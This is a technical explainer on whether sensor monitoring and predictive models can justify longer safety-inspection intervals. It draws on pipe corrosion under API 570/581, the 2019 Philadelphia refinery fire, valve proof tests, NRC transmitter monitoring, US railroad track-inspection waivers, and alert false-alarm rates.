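API 570 normally requires a plant to measure a pipe's wall thickness again within half the pipe's remaining life or a fixed maximum, whichever is shorter. The maximum is 5 years for pipes whose leaks would be most dangerous and 10 years for others. For example, a pipe wall that was 10 millimetres thick when new and is 9.2 millimetres thick after 8 years is losing 0.1 millimetres a year. If it must not fall below 6 millimetres, it has 32 years left. Half of that is 16 years, but the plant must measure the pipe again within 5 years if a leak would be in the most dangerous category.

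In risk-based inspection, engineers base the inspection interval on the probability and consequences of a failure. API allows a plant to use this method instead of the fixed maximum interval. The probability depends partly on how sure the engineers are of the corrosion rate, because the wall may be thinning faster in places nobody has measured.

This invented example uses the same kind of calculation as API 581. Engineers expect a new pipe to lose 0.1 millimetres of wall thickness a year, but they allow for a rate two or four times as high. They want no more than a 1 percent chance that any part of the wall is below 6 millimetres. They give the highest rate a 20 percent probability, and at that rate the wall would reach 6 millimetres in year 10, so the plant has to inspect before then. It inspects in year 8, and the measured loss matches the expected rate.

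| True corrosion rate | Wall reaches 6 mm | Probability before the inspection | After a thorough inspection | After a weak inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 mm a year | Year 40 | 50% | 93.9% | 65.8% |
| 0.2 mm a year | Year 20 | 30% | 5.6% | 23.7% |
| 0.4 mm a year | Year 10 | 20% | 0.4% | 10.5% |

The engineers update the probability of each rate by multiplying it by the chance of getting this inspection result if that rate were the true one. They then scale the three products so that they add to 100 percent. For the thorough inspection, they put those chances at 90, 9 and 1 percent. The first product is 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45, and the others are 0.027 and 0.002. The total is 0.479, so the updated probability of the first rate is 0.45 / 0.479, or 93.9 percent.

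After the thorough inspection, the probability of the fastest corrosion rate is below 1 percent, so the plant can wait until just before year 20, almost 12 years later, to inspect again. A weak inspection measures only a few points and could easily miss the fastest corrosion. Its chances are 50, 30 and 20 percent, which leaves a 10.5 percent probability of the fastest rate, and the plant must inspect again within two years.

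The consequences of a leak determine how much risk the plant accepts. If the pipe contained a toxic gas, the engineers might tolerate only a 0.1 percent chance of a thin wall. Then even the thorough inspection would not justify waiting beyond year 10.

### Where a model's output can enter

A model could provide the initial estimate of the corrosion rate, in place of engineers' judgement or a published table. Engineers would train it on temperatures, flow rates, acid concentrations and past thickness measurements.

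A model could also detect when conditions in the plant no longer match those assumed in the calculation, for instance because a stream has become hotter or a refinery has switched to a more corrosive crude oil. The engineers could then bring the next inspection forward. This is the safest way to use the model, because if it misses a change, the inspection still takes place as scheduled.

Replacing the year 8 inspection with a model's output is riskier. Ultrasonic sensors permanently fixed to the pipe can measure its thickness daily, and a model can separate real thinning from changes in the readings caused by temperature. To use the result in the calculation, engineers need to know how likely the model is to indicate normal corrosion when part of the pipe is corroding four times as fast.

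Each sensor measures only a small patch of wall. If the fast corrosion is a metre away, the model will report a normal rate regardless of the true rate there. The chance of a normal report is then the same in all three rows of the table, so the probabilities stay at 50, 30 and 20 percent however many readings the sensor takes. The plant could lengthen the interval only if it had good reason to believe that the rest of the pipe was corroding like the patch under the sensor.

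### The Philadelphia refinery fire

On 21 June 2019, a pipe elbow ruptured at the Philadelphia Energy Solutions refinery, in a unit that used hydrofluoric acid to make a component of petrol. The escaping cloud was mostly propane, with about 2.5 percent acid, and it caught fire two minutes later. Three explosions followed. The largest threw a 17-tonne piece of a vessel across the Schuylkill River. Five workers and a firefighter had minor injuries. Five days later, the company announced that it was closing the refinery. The official investigation report is the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fire and Explosions at Philadelphia Energy Solutions Refinery Hydrofluoric Acid Alkylation Unit* (2022).

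Acid had corroded the elbow from the inside. The refinery regularly measured wall thickness on this section of piping and had increased the monitoring locations from 41 in 2002 to 141 in 2019, but none was on the elbow that failed. According to WHYY's *Chemical Safety Board says PES refinery explosion ‘did not have to happen’*, a board official said inspectors had checked parts of the section as recently as 2018 but had not checked this elbow for corrosion in 45 years.

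The pipe and its elbows had walls 0.322 inches thick when they went into service around 1973. The refinery's default rule was to replace piping at 0.180 inches. Investigators measured these thicknesses after the accident:

| Part | Thickness in 2019 | Average loss per year | Reaches 0.180 inches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinnest of three neighbouring parts | 0.287 inches | 0.0008 inches | Around 2160 |
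| Failed elbow, average along the outside of the bend | 0.113 inches | 0.0045 inches | Around 2004 |
| Failed elbow, thinnest point | 0.011 inches | 0.0068 inches | Around 1994 |

The last two columns assume steady corrosion. The rupture may also have stretched the metal and made the thinnest point thinner. Even based on its average thickness, the elbow was due for replacement about 15 years before it failed, while the neighbouring parts seemed likely to last another century.

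The elbow was made of the wrong steel. It contained 2.58 percent nickel and copper, compared with 0.03 percent or less in the neighbouring parts. Steel with a lot of nickel and copper corrodes faster in hydrofluoric acid because the film that forms on its surface protects it less. The industry had known of such failures for decades. A 1993 paper described several cases since 1980 in which one component had thinned badly while the pipe next to it had not. A 2003 paper recommended a limit of 0.15 percent for nickel and copper together.

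By 2007, API's guidance for these units included the findings but did not require refineries to check every existing component. The edition in force in 2019 treated the problem as mainly affecting hot piping, but this section ran at only about 100°F (38°C). According to the board, one contributing cause was that neither API nor the refinery's present and previous owners had required a check of every component. In 2021 API began requiring refineries to inspect every carbon steel component and weld in the affected parts of these units at least once.

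A model trained on data from the 141 locations would have predicted a long life for the whole section, and its predictions would have been accurate everywhere anyone checked. Data on the type of steel might not have helped, because a database built from the design documents would have listed the wrong steel for the elbow. The design called for an ordinary grade, and the elbow had a stamp for that grade on top of a faint stamp for a nickel-copper alloy.

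A plant could measure every component once, as API now requires for these units, and then put sensors on the parts that are thinning fastest. The survey would reveal existing differences between components, but the plant would have to repeat it if the process changed or if researchers discovered a new form of corrosion. OSHA does not always require a plant to rebuild old equipment when a code changes, but the employer must still establish and document that the equipment is safe.

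### Proof tests of safety devices

Process plants also have shutdown systems that stay idle until something goes wrong, such as a valve that cuts off the gas supply in an emergency. A *proof test* reveals hidden failures in these systems. IEC 61511, the international standard for these systems in process plants, requires periodic proof tests. Operators are expected to set the test frequency by calculating how likely the system is to fail when needed, and to review it based on experience.

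For a single valve, the calculation uses the same formula as for an aircraft's emergency undercarriage, rearranged:

average probability of failure on demand = failure rate × test interval / 2.

Suppose a valve has 2 dangerous hidden failures per million hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so with yearly tests the average probability that the valve fails when needed is 0.000002 × 8,760 / 2, or 0.9 percent. Testing every five years raises it to 4.4 percent. The standard groups safety functions by *safety integrity level* (SIL). SIL 2 requires an average probability below 1 percent and SIL 1 below 10 percent, so the longer interval would move this valve from SIL 2 to SIL 1.

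Automatic diagnostics could make up for the longer interval if they revealed enough of the dangerous failures early, because only the rest would stay hidden until the next proof test. To bring 4.4 percent back down to 0.9 percent, they would have to reveal 80 percent of the dangerous failures, since 0.2 × 4.4 is about 0.9.

An idle valve produces little data, so the plant has to move it. In a *partial stroke test*, the control system closes the valve a short way and opens it again without stopping the process. A model could compare the air pressure and the speed of movement with earlier tests. These invented failure rates show what it might find:

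| Dangerous failure | Failures per million hours | Can the partial test reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Valve sticks open | 1.0 | Yes |
| Control air is not released | 0.4 | Yes |
| Valve closes too slowly | 0.2 | Perhaps, if the first movement is slow too |
| Valve closes but leaks | 0.4 | No, because the valve never closes fully |

If the model detects every failure in the first three rows, it finds 1.6 of the 2 failures, exactly 80 percent. If it misses the slow closures, it finds 70 percent, and the probability of failure with a test every five years is 1.3 percent. If it instead misses one in ten of all the failures in those rows, it finds 72 percent, and the probability is 1.2 percent. Both probabilities are too high for SIL 2. The proof test has to continue in any case, since it is the only check for leaks.

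The formula also leaves out several things that could make the real risk higher:

| Simplification | What could happen instead |
|---|---|
| The failure rate is constant | Deposits could build up during five idle years and make a stuck valve more likely |
| Diagnostics reveal a failure at once | With monthly partial tests and three days for each repair, 0.9 percent becomes about 0.95 |
| The proof test finds every failure | If yearly tests find 90 percent and the rest stay hidden for 15 years, the average is 2.1 percent |
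| The valve is the only part that can fail | The pressure sensor and the controller can fail too, and the whole function has to stay below 1 percent |

Because of the sensor and controller, even the 0.9 percent for yearly tests leaves very little room within SIL 2.

To claim that the diagnostics reveal 80 percent of failures, the operator needs evidence for each kind of failure and its share of the total failure rate. Engineers can list the ways the valve can fail and deliberately create some of those faults. Service records can show whether the diagnostics had already reported the failures that staff find in proof tests. If the diagnostics caught all of 14 failures, or 21 out of 22, the sample-size formula for prediction models would give 95 percent confidence that they reveal at least 80 percent.

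At a rate of 2 failures per million valve-hours, a plant would need about 800 valve-years of operation to observe 14 failures, or about 8 years with 100 similar valves. The plant should keep its yearly proof tests during that time, both for safety and because they promptly reveal failures that the diagnostics miss.

### Online monitoring in US nuclear power stations

Nuclear power offers the clearest precedent for replacing a fixed schedule. Pressure transmitters measure pressure, water level and flow in a reactor and send the readings to the systems that shut it down in an emergency. Their readings can drift, so staff calibrate them against a known pressure. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), they typically do this once every fuel cycle, which lasts 18 to 24 months. PNNL's *A Review of Sensor Calibration Monitoring for Calibration Interval Extension* notes that a transmitter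 drifting soon after a calibration could give wrong readings until the next one.

The NRC first accepted monitoring as a basis for longer intervals in July 2000, in response to a report from the electricity industry's research institute. Each plant still had to apply for a change to its technical specifications, the part of its licence that includes test requirements, as EPRI (2000) explains. The approval carried fourteen conditions. Plants found a few of the conditions too restrictive and expensive, so they did not use the approval, according to the Department of Energy's *Resolving the Regulatory Issues with Implementation of Online Monitoring Technologies*.

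Analysis and Measurement Services (AMS), a company that tests nuclear instruments, submitted a new method in 2020. The NRC's *Draft Safety Evaluation* describes the method in detail, and an NRC form dates the final evaluation to 11 August 2021.

#### The method

Reactors have several transmitters measuring the same quantity, so engineers can compare their readings. Suppose four transmitters read 100.0, 100.2, 99.8 and 102.0. Their average is 100.5, and the last one is 1.5 above it. If the limit is a difference of 1.0 from the average, staff need to check the calibration of only that transmitter at the next refuelling outage.

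A faulty reading pulls the average towards itself, which makes its error look smaller. Plants therefore also have to use a second calculation, called parity space, which gives less weight to readings that disagree with the rest. They collect data during startup, normal operation and shutdown so that the comparison covers a range of pressures.

AMS's report drew on earlier studies that identified 35 ways the transmitters can fail, and found that drift monitoring could detect 31 of them. Three of the other four are the same problem, a change in the viscosity of the fluid inside, in three types of transmitter. The fourth is a blockage that slows the response of one type. The NRC noted that routine calibrations do not test for these failures either.

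Engineers use *noise analysis* to find slow transmitters. Pressure in a reactor fluctuates slightly all the time, and a slow transmitter smooths out the fastest fluctuations. Noise analysis therefore gives some protection against blockages that comparing averages would miss.

#### The data

AMS reported that about 90 percent of transmitters stay in calibration for longer than a fuel cycle. One of the studies behind the method used calibration records from 18 nuclear plants, and another used records from 41 reactors. The most useful evidence came from Sizewell B in England, which ran the monitoring and the manual calibrations at the same time:

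| Result at Sizewell B | Share of calibrations |
|---|---|
| Monitoring and manual calibration agreed | 81.8% |
| Only the monitoring found drift | 17.7% |
| Only the manual calibration found a problem | 0.5% |

The 0.5 percent is a share of all calibrations, most of them on sound transmitters, so it is not the miss probability. If 10 percent of the transmitters needed adjustment, the monitoring missed 5 percent of those. If 2 percent needed it, the monitoring missed 25 percent. The NRC's summary does not give the number that needed adjustment at Sizewell B, though about 10 percent did in the data behind AMS's general estimate.

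AMS considered the misses acceptable because the usual practice would have led to more human errors and bad calibrations over the same period. At 10 percent, the monitoring would flag about 27 percent of the transmitters, most of them unnecessarily, but staff could still skip calibrating the other 73 percent.

The NRC worried mainly that all the transmitters in a group might drift together. If all four readings rose by 2, their average would also rise by 2 and none would stand out. The NRC asked AMS for evidence, so AMS compared monitoring results with later calibrations for hundreds of transmitters. It found no case of common drift, and Sizewell B had found none over many fuel cycles.

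#### The conditions

Besides relying on that record, the NRC requires plants to set a *backstop*, the longest a group of transmitters can go before staff calibrate at least one of them, even if the monitoring has flagged none. Staff compare that transmitter with an independent pressure standard, so they can discover drift shared by the whole group. The backstop is shorter for groups with a higher risk of shared drift.

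The backstop is one of five conditions for a plant that applies to use the method. The plant also has to propose clear changes to its technical specifications and explain any drift limits that differ from those in AMS's method. It must treat an error as the transmitter's fault until tests show that another part of the measuring circuit caused it. If it had stopped testing transmitter response times because it calibrated the transmitters regularly, it has to reconsider that decision.

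A transmitter that should trigger a reactor shutdown at a very high pressure may never measure that pressure in normal operation, so its everyday readings may not show whether it would be accurate there. If engineers cannot resolve this uncertainty, the transmitter stays on the fixed schedule. The approval covers only pressure, level and flow transmitters, and it does not replace the separate tests of whether each instrument channel works.

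By January 2025 the NRC had allowed six reactors to use the method, two at Vogtle in June 2023 and four at Farley and Hatch. Florida Power & Light's *Fleet License Amendment Request 25-01* (2025), submitted in October 2025, covers seven more reactors. AMS counts six approvals and requests for a further 11 reactors. Under the proposed programme, any transmitter that the plant fails to monitor during a fuel cycle gets a calibration check by the end of the next refuelling outage.

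The method uses averages, fixed limits and an analysis of fluctuations, without machine learning, and engineers can check each step by hand. Other monitoring methods use other measurements in the plant to predict what a sensor should read, and a trained model could make that prediction. To use such a model, a plant would need the NRC to accept a different method.

The case is still a precedent for using monitoring to decide when to do a required safety check. But transmitters are unusually easy to monitor, because each one has others to compare it with, drift is common enough to provide plenty of data, and a calibration shows whether the monitoring was right. Monitoring a gearbox for a rare fatigue crack has none of these advantages.

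### Nuclear regulators on AI

The NRC reviewed its regulations and more than 500 guides to see whether they could accommodate AI. It concluded in October 2024 that they were generally sufficient but that some areas might need more guidance. It repeated this conclusion on its website in November 2026.

One of the areas is software for safety-related uses. The existing guides are adequate for AI but may need additions, according to Nuclear Engineering International's summary of the review. In Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025), an NRC official described the rules as fairly flexible but said it was harder to verify that an AI system is explainable enough to meet them. The agency was still deciding whether to write a single guide for AI.

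The American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators published a joint paper on AI in 2024. According to MeriTalk, they call for continuous monitoring, reliable data, clear documentation and a modular design. These recommendations do not specify how many failures a model must catch.

Explaining the model's output would not settle that either. Participants in an OECD Nuclear Energy Agency project saw great potential in AI for real-time monitoring but found it hard to justify technically. They concluded that explainability alone is not enough for uses with serious safety consequences, according to the American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry*. Even if a model's prediction that the Philadelphia pipe would last another century had been clearly explained and based on 141 accurate measurements, the elbow would still have failed.

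## Reducing inspections in stages: the case of railway track

An operator that has permission to inspect less often can still make the change gradually, and reverse it if the results are bad. One plan has four stages:

| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show | Example of a criterion for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model runs silently beside full inspections | Whether the data arrive, and how many alerts to expect | Which alerts are right, until someone checks them | Complete data from 99% of trips for six months |
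| Staff compare both methods on the same equipment | Which faults each method misses | Faults that both miss | The model finds every dangerous fault that inspectors find, in time for a repair |
| Part of the fleet gets fewer inspections | Whether faults are worse by the time someone finds them | A change in the rate of very rare accidents | No more serious faults than in the rest of the fleet |
| The whole fleet gets fewer inspections | Problems that occur only in some places or seasons | How the fleet would have done on the old schedule | None, but the new schedule lasts only while the fleet stays within set limits |

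If the fleet does worse than a criterion allows, the operator returns to the previous stage. The operator should write down the criteria before seeing the results, because limits set afterwards can be chosen to fit the results.

"Silently" means that the inspectors don't see the model's alerts. If they did, they would look harder at the flagged equipment, and the inspection would seem better than it is. Someone outside the inspection team still has to read the alerts in case one needs action that day.

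The second stage also gives a rough estimate of how many faults both methods missed. Suppose the model finds 40 gearbox faults and the mechanics find 30, with 20 faults on both lists. The mechanics found half of the model's 40. If they also found half of all faults, the total is 60. The two lists together contain 50 different faults, so both methods missed about 10. This works only if the faults that one method misses are no harder than usual for the other to find. If two checks shared a sensor, as at Turøy, their lists would match closely and the estimate would be near zero, even if both had missed many faults.

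In the third stage, both parts of the fleet need the same amount of monitoring. Otherwise, extra monitoring could hide any harm from the missing inspections.

### What the track machines measure

American freight railroads have gone through similar stages with track inspection. Their automated systems mostly measure track geometry (the position and shape of the rails) and do not forecast failures. The case is still useful here because a regulator let automated measurements replace some required safety inspections, step by step and under numerical limits.

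Federal rules require inspectors to look at faster main lines twice a week, on foot or from a slow vehicle. Geometry systems use lasers and motion sensors on a railcar or locomotive to measure the track, including its gauge, which is the distance between the rails. They measure gauge to within 0.04 inches, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's 2021 report to Congress, *Automatic Track Geometry Measurement System Technology Test Programs*. An inspector on foot with good hand tools will probably measure it only to within an eighth of an inch.

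A geometry system can't detect a missing spike or a tree across the line. Cameras can find some other defects, often with the help of machine learning. Murphy (2026) reports that BNSF, one of the largest freight railroads, photographed 165,000 miles of track in 2025 and found 1,900 defects that way. But the Federal Railroad Administration told Congress in *Automated Track Inspection Technologies* (2023) that nobody had yet proven such systems to be as accurate or reliable as visual inspections, and that no combination of available technologies could detect every defect covered by the rules.

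Railroads may run any of these machines as often as they like. They need permission only to do fewer visual inspections.

### The test programmes

In 2018 the agency let BNSF try this on 1,348 miles of track in a coal-hauling region of Nebraska and Wyoming. The approval notice (Federal Railroad Administration, 2018) set out four phases over one year. For the first 60 days, inspectors kept to their usual schedule. From day 121, they had to inspect the main line only twice a month, plus any places identified from the data. A geometry car also ran at least twice a month.

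Each phase limited "unprotected red tags", meaning serious geometry defects where the railroad had not yet slowed the trains. BNSF had to stay below its 2014 baseline of 6.95 per 100 miles in phase 1, then at or below 5.0 in phase 2 and 4.8 in phase 3. Federal inspectors did their own visual inspections in the first phase to provide a baseline, and later checked reported defects on the ground.

Norfolk Southern tested a locomotive-mounted system in three phases on 1,042 miles between Norfolk, Virginia, and Portsmouth, Ohio. Four other large railroads ran similar programmes. None of the five programmes kept to its timetable. BNSF's was planned for one year but grew to five phases and took 28 months, and Norfolk Southern's took 18 months instead of 12.

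The railroads considered the tests a success. FreightWaves' *FRA slows Class I railroad implementation of improved track and train inspections* reports that the rate of geometry defects fell nearly fivefold on Norfolk Southern's route and by 63 percent on a BNSF route between Los Angeles and Chicago. By November 2021, no derailment related to track geometry had occurred on any test route.

Railroads count defects per 100 miles *tested*, so the defect rate can fall without the track improving. If a geometry car runs twice as often and crews repair everything it finds, the rate roughly halves even when defects develop as fast as before, because fewer build up before each run. McBeth (2021) gave North Dakota's legislature figures from BNSF, which had increased its testing in the state from 9,380 miles to 23,212. The defect rate fell by 81 percent, from 12.33 to 2.32, but the number of defects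 fell by only 53 percent, from about 1,157 to 539.

The programmes also measured track geometry more often while reducing visual inspections, so the extra measurements may account for the whole improvement. It would have been better to measure geometry equally often on two similar routes and reduce visual inspections on only one. Several railroads never went below the required number of visual inspections, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's (2025) decision letter to the industry.

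The Hill's *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology* reports that, according to Norfolk Southern, the defects machines can't detect also improved because inspectors had more time for them. If that is right, it is more relevant than any fall in geometry defects, but it is the railroad's own account of an uncontrolled test.

### Refusals and court rulings

In January 2021 the agency gave BNSF a five-year waiver for the test territory and the route between Chicago and Los Angeles. It also set conditions under which BNSF could expand the waiver. BNSF soon asked to add another 4,717 miles, most of them between Chicago and Seattle. In March 2022, under a new administrator, Amit Bose, the agency refused. It told BNSF that an advisory committee, which included railroads and unions, was still working on a common recommendation. The agency also turned down Norfolk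 Southern that year.

BNSF went to court, and in *BNSF Railway Company versus Federal Railroad Administration* (2023) the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that the agency had barely explained its refusal and told it to decide again. The agency refused again, adding that BNSF had not shown that a wider waiver would improve safety. In March 2024 the agency closed the committee's task without a recommendation. Three months later, in *BNSF Railway Company versus Federal Railroad Administration* (2024), the court ordered the agency to expand the waiver.

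The judges held that a waiver only has to be consistent with railroad safety and need not improve it. They also agreed with the agency that the comparison should be between automated inspection with full visual inspections and automated inspection with fewer visual inspections. The test programmes had not separated these two cases well, but the judges decided the case by assessing the agency's reasoning and did not examine the defect data in detail. Judge James Graves agreed that the refusal was unjustified but objected to ordering the expansion, partly because some safety problems become apparent only after years.

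In October 2024 the agency instead proposed requiring larger railroads and passenger railroads to run geometry systems. It said these systems were not a substitute for visual inspections.

### The industry's request and the objections

On 24 April 2025 the Association of American Railroads asked permission to reduce visual inspections from twice a week to twice a month, with a track geometry inspection every month. Railroads would have up to 72 hours to deal with geometry defects, or 48 hours for the most serious ones.

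The track workers' union objected that machines detect only a minority of defect types. Its president, Cardwell (2025), in *Written Testimony of Tony Cardwell*, told Congress that inspectors look for 23 types and that only six concern geometry. The other 17 include rotten ties (the beams under the rails), broken rails and places where water has washed the track away. The union's often-repeated figure that machines can detect 26 percent of defects comes from this count, so it is a share of the categories in the rules, not of the defects on the track or of the dangerous ones.

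The railroads replied that these problems show up in the geometry, because the rails move if ties rot or the stone under them shifts. That is plausible for slow decay, but an obstruction on the line leaves the geometry unchanged, and a washout may happen between two measurement runs. A separate requirement for automated inspections covers cracks inside the rails. The Association of American Railroads' *AAR ATI Waiver Request Fact Sheet* (2025) accepts that people are better at judging vegetation and parts of switches.

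How much protection fewer inspections remove depends on the warning time. Suppose a defect is visible for five days before it can derail a train, and is equally likely to begin on any day. With evenly spaced inspections, the chance that at least one falls within the five days is:

| Schedule | Chance |
|---|---|
| Visual inspection twice a week | 100% |
| Visual inspection once a week | 71% |
| Visual inspection twice a month | 33% |
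| Geometry run once a month | 17%, and only if the defect moves the rails |

Geometry runs could become far more frequent. BNSF now mounts sensors on ordinary locomotives, and Vantuono reports in *FRA Restores ATI Waivers. It's About Time!* that the railroad expects to measure up to 5 million miles a year on its 32,500-mile network. That would average about three runs a week over every mile. More frequent runs would help greatly with fast-developing geometry defects but not with the other 17 types.

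Opponents also pointed to the September 2021 derailment of an Amtrak train on BNSF track near Joplin, Montana, which killed three passengers. In a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2025), twelve senators quoted the accident investigators' view that automated inspections should not replace an inspector who physically examines the track. The line was outside BNSF's waiver territory, so the accident can't show what happens when a railroad reduces visual inspections, but it does show that dangerous track can go unnoticed even on the full schedule.

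The senators' other main objection was to the 72 hours. When an inspector finds a defect, the railroad must repair it immediately or take other action, such as slowing the trains. Under the proposal, passenger trains and trains carrying hazardous chemicals could have run over a known defect for three days.

### The waiver of December 2025

On 5 December 2025 the agency granted part of the request, in a five-year waiver open to all railroads. It allowed visual inspections once a week, the most common frequency in the test programmes, and wanted to see that demonstrated widely before considering anything lower. It also rejected the longer repair times, because BNSF had met stricter ones without difficulty and nobody had justified a change. The main conditions are:

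| Subject | Condition |
|---|---|
| Geometry runs | At least once a month on all main tracks and sidings |
| Serious geometry defects | Repair or other protection as soon as the railroad is notified, and no more than 0.1 per 100 miles tested |
| All geometry defects | Repair or other protection within 24 hours of notification, and no more than 2.0 per 100 miles tested |
| Going back | If either rate is too high, the usual visual schedule returns the next week and stays until both are within limits |
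| Territory | No changes for a year, to keep the data consistent |
| Reporting | Monthly reports, which the agency publishes, and notice of every derailment within 24 hours |

A defect is serious if trains would have to slow down by at least two speed classes to comply with the rules. The industry had wanted to go back to more frequent inspections only after exceeding the limits for two months in a row, but the agency thought this too risky.

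The 24 hours start when a qualified employee has validated the data, not when the machine passes over the defect. Railroads must validate promptly, but the letter sets no specific deadline. If validation took two days, a defect could still go three days without protection.

The rule that automatically restores the old schedule has a larger gap, because both of its limits cover only track geometry. If ties and joints got worse because inspectors came less often, neither rate would rise until the rails moved. Railroads must report what their inspectors find, and the agency can pause the waiver after a track-caused derailment or if its own inspectors' findings differ greatly from the railroad's. But no number of visual defects restores the old schedule automatically. The agency had added a count of visual defects to the measures in BNSF's 2021 waiver, so it could have done something similar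 here.

Averaging can also hide a bad stretch of track. Railroads choose how to group their lines when calculating the rates. Suppose a group has five lines and the railroad tests 100 miles of each. Four lines have one defect each and the fifth has six. That makes ten defects in 500 miles, or exactly 2.0 per 100, so inspectors may visit all five lines once a week.

### The rollout in 2026

BMWED, the track workers' union, gives the first start dates, and the Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026) gives the last:

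| Railroad | Start in 2026 | Track covered |
|---|---|---|
| Union Pacific | 29 March | About 2,200 miles |
| BNSF, southern territory | 5 April | About 23,900 miles with the northern territory |
| CSX | 1 July | More than 4,500 miles |
| BNSF, northern territory | 5 July | Included above |
| Norfolk Southern | 2 August | Includes the line through Altoona, Pennsylvania |

CSX's territory includes parts of the busy east coast corridor. According to Leffler's *FRA Greenlights Expanded Rail Track Tech Tests*, CSX planned to use nine autonomous boxcars, two traditional geometry cars and one locomotive-based system.

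In September, Union Pacific's *What Data Shows About Modern Track Inspections and Rail Safety* (2026) reported no track-caused derailments on its waiver routes. This is weak evidence because it covers little more than five months. Even if those routes normally had one such derailment a year, the chance of having none in that time would be about 64 percent.

It is also unclear how far Union Pacific has reduced visual inspections. The union says it has confirmation that the railroad went down to once a week. Union Pacific says it inspects more than the waiver requires, and that it inspected 17,000 track miles in March and 29,000 in June. If all 29,000 miles were on the waiver routes, each mile was inspected about 13 times in June, compared with nearly nine on the old schedule, though the total may include machine runs. The agency warned that data from a railroad that doesn't reduce visual inspections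 can't show that reducing them is safe.

The same caution applies to the four train derailments just west of Altoona in 2026. Two happened after Norfolk Southern's waiver took effect, but the railroad told the Altoona Mirror that it had not reduced visual inspections in the region and was using the machines only to supplement them.

BMWED also disputes the data behind the waivers. It complains that Union Pacific and BNSF submitted summaries instead of the full geometry measurements, and that none of Union Pacific's groups had complete machine coverage in the period before the waiver. Without that coverage, nobody can establish how good the track was at the start. The union also found cases where inspectors reported defects after a machine had passed. The machine could have missed some of these, but others may have developed later or been of a type it doesn't measure. The union supports a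 bill, the Secure Tracks Act, that would write twice-weekly visual inspections into law.

### Who finds more defects

Supporters of the waiver often cite a BNSF comparison in which machines found 4.54 defects per 100 miles and manual inspections found 0.01. According to The Hill, however, the 4.54 comes from the test section, where BNSF combined machines with reduced visual inspections, so this was not a trial of two separate methods on the same track. The figures also appear to leave out most of what inspectors look for, because BNSF was arguing about geometry defects and 4.54 is close to the limits for geometry defects in its test programme. Later versions tend not to mention that the comparison was about geometry defects. The Washington Times (2023), for example, wrote of "problems" and gave the manual figure as 0.1.

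The records that railroads submitted before starting under the 2025 waiver allow a rough check. The union counted these defects:

| Railroad | Found by inspectors, all types | Found by inspectors, geometry only | Found by machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNSF | 7,142 | 156 | 719 |
| Union Pacific | 645 | 16 | 35 |

If the machines found only geometry defects, they found 4.6 times as many as inspectors did at BNSF and 2.2 times as many at Union Pacific. Since March, Union Pacific has reported a ratio of five. The machines are clearly better than inspectors at finding geometry defects, but these ratios are far below 454 to 1.

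Part of the difference comes from counting defects per mile inspected. An inspector who covers the same track nearly nine times a month adds its mileage to the total each time, which lowers the rate. If BNSF's machines covered each mile once in the month and its inspectors covered it twice a week, the machines found about 3.0 geometry defects per 100 miles inspected and the inspectors about 0.08. This makes the ratio about 40 to 1, while the same defects gave 4.6 to 1 before.

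The order was reversed for the most serious geometry defects, of which BNSF's inspectors found at least 42 and its machines found 10. Large deviations are easy to see, and the inspectors visited the track more often than the machines, so they may have found these defects first. Even so, a missed visit matters most for these defects.

The union's comparison misleads in the other direction. In the first month under the waiver, BNSF's inspectors in the southern territory found 2,560 defects and its machines found 157, or 16 to 1. Most of the 2,560 were probably of types the machines don't measure, and many may have been minor. Union Pacific says routine maintenance could safely deal with 96 percent of the defects its inspectors found on waiver routes. If the same share applies to the 2,100 conditions its inspectors have reported since March, about 84 needed more than routine maintenance, which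 is still a lot compared with the roughly 200 geometry defects its machines found.

Neither total is enough to decide how often people should inspect the track. The agency said it would consider a further reduction after the first year. That year ended on 5 December 2026, if counted from the decision letter. By then Union Pacific had been operating under the waiver for about eight months and Norfolk Southern for about four. The monthly reports list each defect's type, place and severity, so the agency could compare the defects that inspectors now report in ties, joints and switches with those they reported before. If weekly inspections are too infrequent, inspectors should be finding these parts in worse condition, even where the track geometry is good.

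## Responding to alerts and false alarms

A model's alert prevents a failure only if somebody acts on it. Until then, a flaking bearing keeps getting worse, as does a track defect when an employee has yet to validate the data.

### From alert to repair

In this invented example, the chemical plant receives an alert about a bearing in the gearbox of its cooling-water pump. The fastest bearing faults give 14 days of warning.

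| Step | Usual delay | Longest likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data reach the model | Same day | 1 day |
| A second reading confirms the alert | 1 day | 1 day |
| An engineer reads the alert | Same day | 3 days, over a long weekend |
| A mechanic finds the cause | 1 day | 2 days |
| A manager agrees to stop the pump | Same day | 1 day |
| A new bearing arrives | 3 days | 10 days |
| Mechanics fit it | 1 day | 1 day |
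| Total | 6 days | 19 days |

The usual response leaves more than a week to spare, but the slowest one takes five days too long. The long delays will rarely all happen together, but the plant still has to plan for a slow response to a fast fault, because the gearbox will seize in that case.

Keeping a spare bearing on site would cut the longest response to 9 days. Without a spare, the plant could still prevent the failure by shutting down the process and stopping the pump when the manager agrees, which takes at most 8 days. The plant would then lose production while waiting for the bearing, but the wait would not reduce safety. However, a manager facing 10 days of lost production will want to be sure the alert is real.

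Software can remove some of the delay. Veerappan (2026) argues in *From Sensor Alert To Work Order* that many manufacturers already collect predictive data, and that automatically turning alerts into work orders is what helps prevent downtime. This would spare the plant the delay over the long weekend only if a mechanic were on duty to receive the order.

### How many alerts are real

Suppose a model scores every machine in a large fleet once a day, and a fault is developing on one machine-day in 10,000. The model detects 95 percent of the faulty machine-days and raises a false alarm on 0.1 percent of the healthy ones. A million machine-days would include 100 faulty ones, which produce 95 alerts, and 999,900 healthy ones, which produce about 1,000. The share of alerts that are real, called the *precision*, is

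95 / (95 + 1,000) = 8.7 percent.

More than nine in ten alerts are false, even though the model raises a false alert on only one healthy machine-day in a thousand, because healthy days far outnumber faulty ones. If only one machine-day in 100,000 were faulty, fewer than 1 percent of alerts would be correct. Alerts for the rarest failures therefore tend to be the least reliable.

Better detection would hardly raise precision, which would be only 9 percent even if the model caught every faulty day. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01 percent would raise it to 49 percent.

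Counting days can also make the model look better than it is. If the 100 faulty days came from 10 faults that lasted 10 days each, and every false alarm lasted one day, staff would have about 1,000 false cases to investigate and 10 real ones.

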